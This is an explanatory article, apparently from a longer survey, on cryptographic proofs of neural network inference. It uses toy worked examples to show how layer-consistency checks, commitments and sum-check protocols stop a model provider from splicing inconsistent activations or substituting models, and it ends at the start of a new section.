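# Verifiable neural network inference: how proofs stop a model holder from feeding inconsistent inputs to successive layers

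## The problem of inconsistent layer inputs, and the cryptography needed to state it

Verifiable neural network inference is a group of cryptographic methods that let one party convince another that a particular output came from a particular neural network. The model holder, or prover, has the weights (the numbers that training produced), runs the network and produces a proof. The verifier checks the proof without rerunning the network, and usually without seeing the weights. Most of the work dates from 2017 and later. Much of the recent interest comes from the sale of access to large language models, where a customer sends a prompt to somebody else's computer and gets text back but can't observe the computation.

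A network computes in steps, called layers. If h_0 is the input in numerical form, layer l computes

h_l = f_l(h_(l-1); W_l)

where W_l stands for the weights of that layer and f_l for a fixed operation, typically a matrix multiplication followed by some simple non-linear function. Each h_l is an activation: the vector or matrix of numbers that one layer puts out and the next takes in. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, uses this notation for transformers, the design behind current language models, and there h_l is a matrix with one row for each token (roughly, each piece of a word) in the prompt.

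Proving the whole chain at once takes a lot of computation. Wang puts a single circuit for GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million weights, at more than a billion constraints, which are equations the prover must satisfy together. So a number of systems split the network at the layer boundaries and prove each layer separately. But then all the proofs can be valid even if the layers ran on inconsistent data. These systems therefore also need to ensure that each layer's input equals the output of the layer or layers that feed it, a requirement called layer consistency.

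### Why a model holder might cheat

Running a large model costs money, and the customer can't see which model ran. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider that sells access to a model with 405 billion weights but secretly serves one with 70 billion. The provider might also serve a quantised copy of the right model, with its weights rounded to fewer bits. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats quantisation from 16-bit to 4-bit weights as the cost-saving cheat that keeps the same underlying weights. Some substitutions may be innocent, as when a busy service reroutes requests to a less loaded model. But a provider can also deliberately hide a substitution by recognising well-known test questions, answering them with the genuine model or cached replies, and sending all other requests to the cheaper model.

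A model holder may have motives other than saving money. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. The company may care about one specific output and want it to carry the authority of a model that has passed an audit. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, also consider a lazy provider that returns random predictions and one with a bug in its serving code.

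There is some evidence of model substitution, but it comes from "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from such services, and 11 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's replies to crafted prompts with those of known models. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and around 37% through each of the shadow services they examined. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports substitution but doesn't prove it or establish intent. They audited three of the 17 services they found and used the official providers as the baseline, so the results don't show that a large laboratory swaps its own models.

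Outsiders have limited ability to check which model a provider is running. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the outputs of full-precision models from those of their quantised copies, but accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance. Tests that use the model's reported token probabilities work better, but many providers don't disclose them. Even a very good statistical test assesses only the service in general, and can't establish whether the advertised model produced a particular denial of a claim. A proof is the natural tool for checking an individual output.

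### Two true proofs and a false answer

As an example, consider a two-layer network with input x = (2, 1). The first layer multiplies the input by the weight matrix W_1, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer multiplies the result by the single-row matrix W_2 = (1, −2) and applies no activation function.

In an honest run, the first row gives 2 + 1 = 3 and the second gives 2 − 1 = 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the activation is h_1 = (3, 1). The second layer then outputs 3 − 2 = 1.

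Now suppose the model holder wants the output to be 7. It proves that layer 1 takes (2, 1) to (3, 1) and that layer 2 takes (7, 0) to 7, since 7 − 0 = 7. Both statements are true. It then submits both proofs and claims that the network's output for (2, 1) is 7. Both proofs contain only correct equations and use the right weights, but the claimed inference is false.

The cheater can take the vector (7, 0) from a real query. The input (3, 4) gives 7 and −1 in the first layer, and ReLU turns that into (7, 0). The proof for layer 2 could therefore be a valid one left over from another customer's query. No plausibility test on the activation would help, because the first layer can produce (7, 0). The cheater can also get any other output, because for t ≥ 0 the activation (t, 0) yields t and (0, t) yields −2t.

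The fault is easier to see in logical form. With hidden activations, the two separate proofs establish

there is an h with h = f_1(x; W_1), and there is an h′ with y = f_2(h′; W_2)

while the customer wants

there is one h with h = f_1(x; W_1) and y = f_2(h; W_2).

The separate statements don't imply the joint one, because nothing forces h and h′ to be the same. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2022) face this problem in *pvCNN*, where they prove the layers of an image-recognition network separately, partly because convolutions and activation functions suit different kinds of circuit. In their setting, two firms each run half of the network and may collude. The paper therefore adds a relation to the layer proofs that requires each layer's inputs, from the second layer on, to agree with the previous layer's outputs. Designs differ in how they enforce such a relation. The earliest systems use sum-check,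 an interactive protocol for checking large sums, to pass one claim down through the network instead of proving each layer separately.

### Why the verifier can't just compare the activations

The obvious fix is to send h_1 in the open. Each layer proof would then refer to a public vector, and the verifier could see that (3, 1) differs from (7, 0).

This reveals the model's weights. Suppose the verifier can send queries and see h_1 each time. The query (1, 0) returns (1, 1). Both entries are positive, so ReLU left them unchanged, and (1, 1) is the first column of W_1. The query (2, 1) returns (3, 1), which must be twice the first column plus the second, so the second column is (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1). Two queries have exposed the whole layer. Real layers are wider and take more queries, but the same method works, and a company that sells access to its weights won't accept this exposure.

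The other obstacle is size, which matters more for larger models. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and activations 768 numbers wide. For a prompt of 128 tokens, the 13 activations from h_0 to h_12 contain about 1.3 million numbers, or 2.6 megabytes at two bytes each. This is about thirty times the roughly 83 kilobytes that Wang reports for a full set of 12-layer proofs, but it is still easy to download. A model with 80 layers of width 8,192 and a prompt of 10,000 tokens would need about 13 gigabytes for a single forward pass, and the verifier would have to read all of it. Secrecy is therefore the main reason not to send the verifier a small network's activations, but for a large network size would be reason enough, even if the weights were public.

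### What the proof has to tie down

A sound proof of inference has to fix the weights, the network's input and output, and the match between each layer's output and the next layer's input. In the toy network, the cheater can reach 7 if any one of these is not fixed.

If nothing fixes the weights, the model holder can replace W_2 with (3, −2). The second layer still receives the correct activation, (3, 1), so the layer inputs are consistent. The output, 9 − 2 = 7, is computed correctly but with the wrong model.

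The remedy is a commitment, a short value that fixes some data without revealing them. Luck and colleagues write it as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message and ρ is a fresh random string. The simplest version is a cryptographic hash of m with ρ appended. A commitment should be hiding, meaning that com leaks nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages. The model holder publishes a commitment to its weights once, perhaps during an audit, and every later proof must use the committed weights. Kang and colleagues compute a hash of the hidden weights within the proof and make the hash public. Wang uses a Merkle root, the single hash at the top of a tree of hashes, which lets the prover show that one layer's weights belong to the committed model without opening the rest. Luck and colleagues note that if the weights are public,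 the parties can skip the commitment and need no secrecy in the proof.

The proof must also show that the first layer's input matches the x that the customer sent, and that the last layer's output matches the y that the customer received. Otherwise, a model holder could run the right weights consistently on (3, 4), get 7, and present it as the answer to (2, 1). This is normally the easy part, since the customer knows both values and they can appear in the proof's public statement. If the input must stay private from whoever checks the proof, the statement contains a commitment to it instead.

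The boundaries between layers still need a safeguard. In the cheat with (7, 0), the weights are the committed ones, the first layer takes in the true x and the last layer puts out the announced y, so the other two safeguards hold, yet the answer is false. *NanoZK* protects each boundary with a commitment to the activation, which the proofs on both sides share. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes the requirement in terms of an execution trace, a single list of all the activation values in a run. Every neuron has exactly one entry, and its parents, the neurons that feed it, are known because the network's architecture is public. A single trace rules out the splice because the entry for the first neuron of h_1 can't be both 3 and 7. If it's 3, and the other entry is the honest 1, the second layer doesn't produce 7, and if it's 7, the first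 layer's equation fails.

Real networks have more connections between layers than a plain chain. Transformers, for example, use residual connections throughout. These add an earlier activation to a later one, so a single output is used in two places. The proof must show separately that each use takes the same data.

### Statements, witnesses and two kinds of soundness

Cryptographers use a relation R between a statement and a witness to describe what a proof establishes. The statement is public and here contains x, y and the commitment to the weights. The witness is the private data that make the statement true, here the weights and all intermediate activations. R holds when the statement and witness satisfy every equation of the network.

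Luck and colleagues list the properties that such proofs need. Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness always succeeds. Soundness means that a prover can get a false statement accepted only with negligible or some stated small probability. Knowledge soundness is stronger and requires that a prover whose proof is accepted know a valid witness. The definition makes "know" precise by requiring an extractor, which is an efficient algorithm with access to the prover's inner workings. The extractor must output a valid witness with probability at least p_acc − κ, where p_acc is the probability that the verifier accepts and κ is a small number called the knowledge error.

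The difference between the two sounds scholastic, but layer consistency can hang on it. Wang commits to an activation such as (3, 1) with a value of the form

B = 3·G_1 + 1·G_2 + r·U

where G_1, G_2 and U are fixed public elements of a group and r is a random blinding number. This hides the activation perfectly, and the reason it does so is that for every other vector some blinding number gives the same B. In particular there exists an r′ with 7·G_1 + 0·G_2 + r′·U = B. So the statement "some opening of B makes layer 2 output 7" is true! Ordinary soundness only rules out false statements and has no grip on it. What the cheater can't do is find r′, because that would mean solving a discrete logarithm problem, which everyone believes to be infeasible in the groups concerned. Knowledge soundness turns this into a guarantee. From an accepted proof of layer 1 the extractor obtains one opening of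 B, and from an accepted proof of layer 2 another. If they differ, somebody has broken the binding property, and so (outside a negligible fraction of cases) they agree. Wang's soundness proof takes this step at every boundary.

The guarantee is conditional, then. It covers provers with limited computing power, under assumptions about which problems are hard.

A zero-knowledge proof protects the prover because the verifier learns nothing from it beyond the truth of the statement. Formally, a simulator that doesn't have the witness can produce transcripts that no efficient observer can distinguish from real ones. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is much shorter than the computation, often of constant or logarithmic size, and "argument" means that soundness holds only against computationally bounded provers. Non-interactivity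 matters because a third party can check the proof later, for example in a dispute, as Kang and colleagues point out.

### Random challenges, and how to do without a verifier who sends them

Most of these proofs rely on random spot checks. Suppose a prover has committed to two vectors and claims they are equal. The verifier picks a random number r, and the prover has to show that a_1 + a_2·r equals b_1 + b_2·r. For (3, 1) and (7, 0), this compares 3 + r with 7, and the two agree only when r = 4. If the verifier draws r from about 2^254 values, a cheating prover has practically no chance of passing. Longer vectors give polynomials in r of higher degree, and two different polynomials can agree at no more points than their degree.

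The prover must commit before learning r, because a cheater who knew that r would be 4 could pick this pair of vectors.

The Fiat-Shamir transformation removes the need for a live verifier by replacing the verifier's random challenges with hash outputs (alinush, *Fiat-Shamir transform*). The prover hashes the messages it has produced so far, including commitments, and uses the result as the challenge r. The verifier later recomputes the hash. Changing anything in the commitment changes the hash unpredictably, so the prover still can't choose its data to suit the challenge.

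A cheater gets only one attempt in a live exchange, but with a hash it can vary its blinding number and recompute until a convenient r appears. If r came from only 101 possible values, about a hundred attempts would be enough, so a non-interactive proof needs a far smaller error probability than an interactive one. For a general protocol with μ challenges and error ε, a cheater who computes Q hashes may succeed with probability of about Q^μ·ε, which grows quickly in a protocol that issues fresh challenges at every layer. A stronger property called round-by-round soundness, which alinush also discusses, avoids this loss. Real hash functions only approximate a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are truly random, but Mittelbach and Venturi (2016) observed in *Fiat–Shamir for Highly Sound Protocols is Instantiable* that the known positive results treat the hash function as one.

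### Turning a network into whole numbers

Neural networks normally compute with floating-point numbers, but proof systems work in a finite field. Here, that means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where every sum or product wraps around at p. Kang and colleagues use a 254-bit prime. The prover translates the network into an arithmetic circuit, a set of additions and multiplications in this field, and the proof shows that all of the circuit's equations hold.

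In the toy network with the small prime p = 101, negative numbers sit at the upper end, so −1 becomes 100 and −2 becomes 99. The second row of W_1 gives 2 + 100 = 102, which wraps around to 1, matching 2 − 1. The output is 3 + 99 = 102, which also wraps around to 1. ReLU is harder to compute because a field has no built-in notion of "greater than zero". The circuit has to check whether a value lies in the lower half, from 0 to 50, and many systems do this with a lookup table. Too small a prime would also corrupt the arithmetic. With p = 101, a true sum of 60 would be read as −41, and ReLU would set it to 0. In the networks that Kang and colleagues prove, intermediate values need at most 32 bits, so a 254-bit prime is more than large enough.

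Fractions must be quantised, so Kang and colleagues store each weight and activation as an 8-bit integer w_q with a zero point z and a scale s. The real value is (w_q − z)·s. With z = 128 and s = 1/20, for example, the stored number 148 means 1.0 and 88 means −2.0. The scale is itself a floating-point number, so they replace it with a fraction a/b of whole numbers.

After each multiplication, the result must be scaled back to 8 bits. This requires division with rounding, but division in a field doesn't round. Modulo 101, 7 divided by 2 is 54, because 2 × 54 = 108 ≡ 7. Usually the prover therefore supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that 7 = 2q + r. The correct values are q = 3 and r = 1, but q = 54 and r = 0 also satisfy the equation, so the circuit must also check that both numbers are small. Without this range check, the prover could cheat within a single layer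 even if every layer's input matched the previous layer's output.

With quantisation, checking that one layer's output matches the next layer's input means checking that field elements are equal. If two layers both store the number 148 but use different scales, they represent different activations, so the scales have to be part of the fixed description of the model. The proof also applies to the quantised network rather than the floating-point original, and Kang and colleagues accept a slight loss of accuracy for this. A quantised copy is one of the substitutions that Cai and colleagues warn customers about, but here the model holder discloses the quantisation and commits to the rounded weights in advance, and the customer can find out how well that version performs before relying on it.

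## 2017 to 2021: passing one claim down through the layers with sum-check

The cheat with (7, 0) works because two separate proofs let the model holder use two different activations. In the sum-check approach, the model holder never supplies an activation. The verifier starts from the announced output, and the prover reduces it to a claim about the last layer's input, expressed as a single number. That input is also the previous layer's output, so the prover can reduce the claim again. This repeats until the claim is about the customer's own x, where the verifier does the arithmetic alone.

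Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published the sum-check protocol in 1992. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum built on it with a protocol for computations arranged in layers, now known as GKR after their initials. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) adapted GKR to neural networks.

### Turning an activation into a polynomial

The first step is to boil a whole activation down to one number. Take the honest activation h_1 = (3, 1) from the toy network and label its two entries 0 and 1. Its multilinear extension is the straight line through those values:

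h̃_1(t) = 3·(1 − t) + 1·t = 3 − 2t

Setting t = 0 gives the first entry, and setting t = 1 gives the second. But t can be any element of the field. At t = 5 the polynomial equals −7, a value that depends on both entries. The example uses arithmetic modulo 97, so −7 is the same element as 90.

A vector with 2^ℓ entries needs ℓ variables, because ℓ binary digits are enough to number the entries. Its extension is

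ṽ(t_1, …, t_ℓ) = Σ_b v_b · Π_i (t_i if b_i = 1, otherwise 1 − t_i)

where b runs over all strings of ℓ bits. "Multilinear" means that no variable appears with a power above one, and exactly one polynomial of this kind fits a given vector. A matrix works the same way, with one group of variables for the row and another for the column.

Different vectors have different extensions, and two extensions agree on at most a fraction ℓ/p of all points, where p is the size of the field. The cheater's vector (7, 0) extends to 7 − 7t, which equals 3 − 2t only where 5t = 4, or t = 59 modulo 97. Two different vectors can therefore nearly always be told apart by comparing their extensions at one random point. Balbás, Fiore and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing*, call the value at such a point a fingerprint. They note that it is weaker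 than a collision-resistant hash, because it works only if the vector is fixed before the verifier draws the point.

### The sum-check protocol, round by round

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products. Sum-check lets a prover justify such a sum without the verifier adding up the terms.

To see more than one round, take a layer with four inputs, the activation (3, 1, 2, 4) and the weights (1, −2, 1, −1). The output is 3 − 2 + 2 − 4 = −1. With two variables, the extensions are

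h̃(t_1, t_2) = 3 − t_1 − 2t_2 + 4t_1t_2

w̃(t_1, t_2) = 1 − 3t_2 + t_1t_2

and the prover claims that the product h̃·w̃, summed over the four points where t_1 and t_2 are each 0 or 1, equals −1.

In round one the prover leaves t_1 free, sums the product over t_2 = 0 and t_2 = 1, and sends the polynomial g_1(t_1) = 3t_1² − 6t_1 + 1. The verifier checks that g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 1 − 2 = −1, as claimed. It then draws a random value for t_1, say 2, and computes g_1(2) = 1. The remaining claim is that the product, with t_1 fixed at 2, sums to 1 over the two values of t_2.

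In round two the prover sends g_2(t_2) = 1 + 5t_2 − 6t_2². The verifier checks that g_2(0) + g_2(1) = 1 + 0 = 1, draws t_2 = 3, and computes g_2(3) = −38. This reduces the sum to the single claim that h̃(2, 3)·w̃(2, 3) = −38. In the honest case the factors are 19 and −2, so the claim holds.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 8,192 products takes 13 rounds. The prover sends only the three coefficients of a quadratic per round.

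Now suppose the claimed total is wrong. The true g_1 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a random draw lands on one of those points with probability at most d/p. Otherwise the prover enters the next round with another false claim. Over ℓ rounds, the chance of escaping detection, called the soundness error, is at most ℓd/p. In this example it is 4/97, or about 4%, which is too high for practical use. With a prime near 2^61 it falls below two in a billion billion. The bound doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve, so it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

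### From a layer's output to its input

Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, fitted sum-check to matrix multiplication. If C = A·B, then every entry of C is a sum over the shared index of A and B, and the same equation holds for the extensions at any points r_1 and r_2:

C̃(r_1, r_2) = Σ_y Ã(r_1, y)·B̃(y, r_2)

where y runs over the strings of bits that number the shared index. The left side is a fingerprint of the output. Sum-check on the right side leaves one value of Ã and one of B̃, which are fingerprints of the two inputs.

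For n × n matrices, the prover does on the order of n² steps beyond the multiplication itself, which takes on the order of n³ steps by the schoolbook method. An older test by Freivalds, which multiplies both sides by a random vector, adds equally little work, but its verifier needs all the matrices. Thaler notes that his protocol is much better suited to computations that multiply matrices repeatedly. A neural network is such a computation, and with Thaler's protocol the prover never has to send the verifier the intermediate products.

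In the toy network, W_2 = (1, −2) extends to 1 − 3t. For the honest output, 1, the prover sends

g(t) = (3 − 2t)(1 − 3t) = 6t² − 11t + 3

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 − 2 = 1 and draws t = 5. Then g(5) = 98, which is 1 modulo 97. The weight factor at that point is 1 − 15 = −14, so the activation factor must be −7, because (−7)·(−14) = 98. The only claim left to check from the second layer is h̃_1(5) = −7.

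That is a claim about the first layer's output. The extension of W_1 is 1 − 2sj, with s for the row and j for the column, and x = (2, 1) extends to 2 − j. In this run ReLU leaves both entries unchanged, so the example can ignore it for now. With s = 5 the first layer requires

h̃_1(5) = Σ_j (1 − 10j)(2 − j) = 2 − 9 = −7

which matches. One more round of sum-check, with the challenge j = 4, reduces this to (−39)·(−2) = 78. The verifier computes the −2 itself, from the x that the customer sent.

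The cheater who wants the output 7 has to start the same way. Using the substitute (7, 0), it sends (7 − 7t)(1 − 3t) = 21t² − 28t + 7, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. At t = 5 this leaves the claim h̃_1(5) = −28, but applying the first layer to the customer's x gives −7. The cheater can only send another false polynomial, and it ends up with a false statement about x, which the verifier can check.

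Two of the 97 possible challenges would have let the cheat succeed. At t = 59 the two activations have the same fingerprint. At t = 65 the weight factor 1 − 3t is zero, so the activation drops out of the equation and the cheater can switch to the honest value. The cheat's chance of success is therefore 2/97, which equals the bound d/p for one round with a quadratic.

The second layer's sum-check leaves a value unproven, and the first layer's sum-check must prove that same value, which x and W_1 determine. This keeps the layers consistent. In the logical form used earlier, separate proofs show that some h exists for the first layer and some h′ for the second, and the two could differ. Here the prover supplies neither.

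This requires the weights to be fixed before the verifier draws any challenge. A model holder who could choose W_1 after seeing t = 5 would only have to multiply each of its entries by four to make the first layer give −28.

GKR extends the idea to any computation that consists of additions and multiplications in layers. If V_i(a) is the value at position a of layer i, each value in the next layer is

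V_(i+1)(y) = Σ_(a,b) [add(y, a, b)·(V_i(a) + V_i(b)) + mult(y, a, b)·V_i(a)·V_i(b)]

Here add(y, a, b) is 1 if gate y adds the values at a and b, and 0 otherwise, while mult does the same for multiplication. These functions describe the wiring, which is public. Sum-check turns a fingerprint of layer i + 1 into fingerprints of layer i, and the protocol repeats this step from the output back to the input.

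The verifier's time grows with the size of the input, plus the number of layers times the logarithm of the circuit size. The prover's time was the obstacle for years. For circuits with regular wiring, Thaler reduced it to a constant multiple of the circuit size. In his 2013 experiments, his prover was 200 to 250 times faster than the previous implementation, and less than ten times slower than a plain C++ program that only evaluated the circuit.

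### When one activation feeds several places

V_i appears twice in the GKR equation, at a and at b, so each layer leaves two claims about the previous one. If the prover had to prove each claim separately, the number of claims would double with every layer and reach 65,536 after 16 layers. Residual connections cause the same problem in a neural network. One step multiplies h_1 by a matrix and a later step adds h_1 to something else, so the proof ends up with two claims about h_1 at different points.

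Suppose these claims are h̃_1(5) = −7 and h̃_1(2) = −1. The verifier draws a random multiplier, say 10, and combines them into −7 + 10·(−1) = −17. The extension's value at t is the sum of the vector's two entries, weighted by 1 − t and t. The weights are −4 and 5 at the first point and −1 and 2 at the second, so the combined weights are −14 and 25. With the entries 3 and 1, the sum is −42 + 25 = −17. Because this is a single sum over one vector, one run of sum-check reduces it to a single claim, for example h̃_1(3) = −3, and the proof continues down the layers from that claim.

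Merging also forces the two uses to be consistent. If the residual branch had used (7, 0), its claim at t = 2 would have been −7 instead of −1, and the combined claim would have been −77, which is false for the real h_1. If both claims are false, their errors can cancel, but only for one value of the multiplier. Balbás and colleagues generalise the method to any number of claims and give its soundness error as (2ℓ + 1)/p.

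Plain GKR also restricts each layer to drawing on the layer directly before it, so a value needed further ahead has to pass through every layer in between. Virgo++, a protocol by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, removes this restriction for arbitrary circuits. It reduces a claim about one layer to claims about the values that feed it, whichever layers they come from, and the prover's time stays linear in the size of the circuit.

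### SafetyNets: public weights and squared activations

Ghodsi and colleagues say SafetyNets is, to their knowledge, the first approach to verifiable execution of deep networks on an untrusted cloud. In their setting, the customer already has the weights and wants to save computing time. The risk is that a lazy provider runs a simpler network or that malware alters the answers.

Sum-check works on polynomials, and ReLU isn't a polynomial of any reasonable degree over a finite field, so Ghodsi and colleagues replace it with squaring. They also replace max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region of an image, with the sum over the region. The final layer can use softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, because the server sends the scores and the client computes the softmax.

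Squaring still needs its own sum-check, because squaring a layer's fingerprint doesn't give the fingerprint of the squared values. If the toy network squared (3, 1) to get (9, 1), the result would extend to 9 − 8t, which is −31 at t = 5, but squaring the fingerprint of (3, 1) gives (−7)² = 49. The proof therefore writes the fingerprint as a weighted sum of the squared entries, here −4·9 + 5·1 = −31, and runs sum-check on that sum. This produces a claim about the layer's values before squaring, which Thaler's protocol then handles. The two kinds of step alternate down to x.

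The tests used small networks, even by the standards of 2017. One had two convolutional layers and a final fully connected layer, and classified handwritten digits from MNIST. The other had three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each, and recognised speech sounds from the TIMIT recordings. Accuracy was 99.4% on the digits and about 75% on speech, and squaring performed about as well as ReLU in the same networks.

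On the speech network, with batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs, the client checked the proofs 8 to 82 times faster than it could have run the network. The server's running time rose by about 5%. For a batch of 2,048, the two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes during the proof. Checking each layer separately would have meant sending the activations, and a single hidden layer for that batch has about 4.1 million of them, or about 33 megabytes at eight bytes each. The weights here are public, so the activations hold no secrets, and the only benefit of not sending them is that less data is exchanged.

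The soundness error is at most 3b·Σn_i / p, where b is the batch size and Σn_i is the total width of all layers, including the input. For the speech network with a batch of 2,048 and p = 2^61 − 1, this bound is about one in 47 billion. The guarantee is unconditional, like that of sum-check itself.

These numbers are good, but they depend mostly on large batches. The client has to read all the weights to evaluate the extension of every weight matrix at a random point. It does this once per batch, so a client with a single question would gain little. If any answer is wrong, the client also rejects the whole batch.

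Squaring also makes values grow too large in deeper networks. SafetyNets multiplies its inputs by a scale factor to turn them into whole numbers, and each squaring squares that factor too. Ten squarings would turn a factor of 16 into 16^1024, which has more than 1,200 digits. Even in Ghodsi and colleagues' shallow networks, some scale factors produced values too large for p = 2^61 − 1, and they switched to the larger prime 2^127 − 1 for two of the three tasks.

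### zkCNN: hidden weights, ReLU and a real image network

Four years later, *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) applied the same reduction to a network whose weights the verifier never sees. At each layer, sum-check leaves one claim about the weights, such as W̃_2(5) = −14. The SafetyNets client checks this claim itself, whereas the zkCNN prover commits to the weights in advance with a polynomial commitment, which fixes a whole polynomial and later lets the prover show its value at one chosen point without revealing the rest. The model holder therefore cannot adjust W_1 after seeing the challenges. The guarantee now depends on the commitment being binding, so it covers only provers with limited computing power.

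ReLU comes back through bit decomposition. For each value that enters a ReLU, the prover supplies a sign bit s and the binary digits b_i of the absolute value. The proof then shows that

- every supplied bit is 0 or 1, by checking that b·(1 − b) = 0;
- the bits rebuild the value that the layer computed, z = (1 − 2s)·Σ b_i·2^i;
- the output of the ReLU is (1 − s)·Σ b_i·2^i.

For the query (3, 4), the toy network's first layer computes 7 and −1. The value 7 has sign bit 0 and digits 111, so it passes through unchanged. The value −1 has sign bit 1, so the output is 0. All three conditions are polynomial equations, so sum-check can handle them.

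The number of digits must also be small enough that no two values share a field element. Modulo 97, five digits cover the values from −31 to 31 without overlap. With six digits, the prover could present −40 as +57, which is the same field element, and ReLU would output 57 instead of 0. Dropping the lowest few digits also rescales a number by dividing it by a power of two and rounding. This prevents the runaway growth in values that limits SafetyNets.

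Bit decomposition weakens the argument that no second activation enters the proof, because the prover supplies the bits as new data and the next layer's input is built from them. Without the second condition, a cheater could supply the bits of (7, 0) in the run on (2, 1) and get the output 7 again. Layer consistency at every ReLU therefore depends on the equation that ties the bits to z, and the proof passes the claim about z down the network.

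The other obstacle was convolution, in which a layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and adds up products at every position. Writing this out gate by gate makes a large circuit with awkward wiring. Liu and colleagues instead use the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which turns convolution into multiplication entry by entry. The proof covers the transforms of image and kernel, the multiplication, and the transform back. An FFT is multiplication by a fixed matrix whose entries are powers of one number, so it has the form that Thaler's protocol needs, and Liu and colleagues exploit the pattern in that matrix to speed up the prover. Because the prover already has the result, proving a transform of n values takes time proportional to n, while computing it takes n·log n.

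Liu and colleagues tested the scheme on a 15-million-weight version of VGG16, a 16-layer image-recognition network. The original, built for larger photographs, has about 138 million weights. Generating a proof took 88.3 seconds, and the verifier checked it in 59.3 milliseconds. The proof was 341 kilobytes. The scheme can also prove how accurate a secret network is on a public set of images, and Liu and colleagues tested this with 20 images.

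According to its abstract, zkCNN is 1,264 times faster than existing schemes. That figure is only an estimate relative to an earlier system, vCNN, according to the talk summary published with the paper. The summary also gives a speedup of 213 times over another system, ZEN, on the much smaller network LeNet-5.

All these timings are historical. *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer system for the same kind of network, and other groups have applied sum-check to language models.

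A commitment alone does not hide the weights, because sum-check messages leak information. The claim h̃_1(5) = −7 is a linear equation in the two entries of the activation. If the customer repeats the query and the second challenge is 2, the claim −1 gives a second equation, and solving the two yields (3, 1). The customer can then work out the weights as if the activations had been public. The usual remedy is a zero-knowledge version of sum-check, in which the prover adds random masking polynomials so that the messages look random but the checks still work. Balbás and colleagues note that the fingerprints passed between layers also need masking.

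According to a note in TAMUCrypto's *zkCNN* repository, the current version of the public code lacks the complete zero-knowledge property. The program also computes each layer's scale and zero point from the data that pass through it, instead of reading them from a fixed configuration file. That is fine for timing experiments, but a deployed system would have to fix those numbers in advance.

Both systems are built on interactive protocols in which the verifier sends fresh challenges at every layer. Removing the interaction requires the Fiat-Shamir transformation, which adds assumptions that have proved delicate, particularly for GKR.

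### A common framework for sum-check proofs

By 2023 there were efficient sum-check protocols for matrix multiplication, Fourier transforms and general circuits, but each system had its own proof of security and was hard to extend. Balbás and colleagues identified what these protocols have in common. They define a verifiable evaluation scheme for a function f as an interactive protocol that begins with a fingerprint of f's output and ends with a fingerprint of its input. The verifier handles only the fingerprints, not the data behind them.

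The security condition runs from input to output, the reverse of the protocol. If the input fingerprint is correct and the verifier accepts, then the output fingerprint is also correct, except with negligible probability. The condition guarantees nothing if the input fingerprint is wrong. This seems weak for a layer in the middle of a network, where the verifier can't tell whether the input fingerprint is correct.

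The composition theorem in Balbás and colleagues shows that this is enough. To verify f_2(f_1(x)), the prover and the customer run the scheme for f_2 first, then pass the fingerprint it produces to the scheme for f_1. The customer can check the fingerprint of x directly. If it's correct, then so are the fingerprints of f_1(x) and the final output. The layers only need to use the same kind of fingerprint. Running times, message lengths and soundness errors add up across layers. The theorem also allows f_2 to take inputs besides f_1(x), as required in networks whose layers don't form a simple chain. If the input or the weights are secret, the prover commits to them and proves that the last fingerprints match the commitments.

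With this in place, supporting a new kind of layer only requires designing a scheme for that layer. Balbás and colleagues do so for convolution. They found that zkCNN's use of the FFT takes three proofs for one operation and pads the kernel to the size of the image, even though kernels are usually tiny. They instead write convolution as an ordinary matrix product, so Thaler's protocol applies directly. For a 3 × 3 image and a 2 × 2 kernel, the image values that the kernel covers at each of its four positions become one row of a 4 × 4 matrix, and the kernel becomes a column of four numbers.

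The centre pixel of the image appears in all four rows of that matrix. If the prover could fill in the matrix freely, it could give that pixel four different values, making the inputs inconsistent within a single layer. A separate sum-check prevents this by tying the rearranged matrix to the original activation. Balbás and colleagues report that, in benchmarks, their convolution prover is up to five times faster than the previous best and produces proofs up to ten times shorter. They also use the framework to build what they call the first dedicated proof system for recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly to a sequence.

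A fingerprint takes less work than a commitment because nobody has to make it binding, which is part of why the prover is fast. But it is useful only within the run that produced it. The value −7 identifies h_1 at the point t = 5, which isn't drawn until the second layer's sum-check. So the prover has to prove the first layer after the second, and it has to store every activation or recompute it when the proof reaches that layer. Different machines can't prove different layers of the same run independently, and no layer's proof is complete by itself.

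## 2019 to 2022: separate proofs for each layer, linked by commitments

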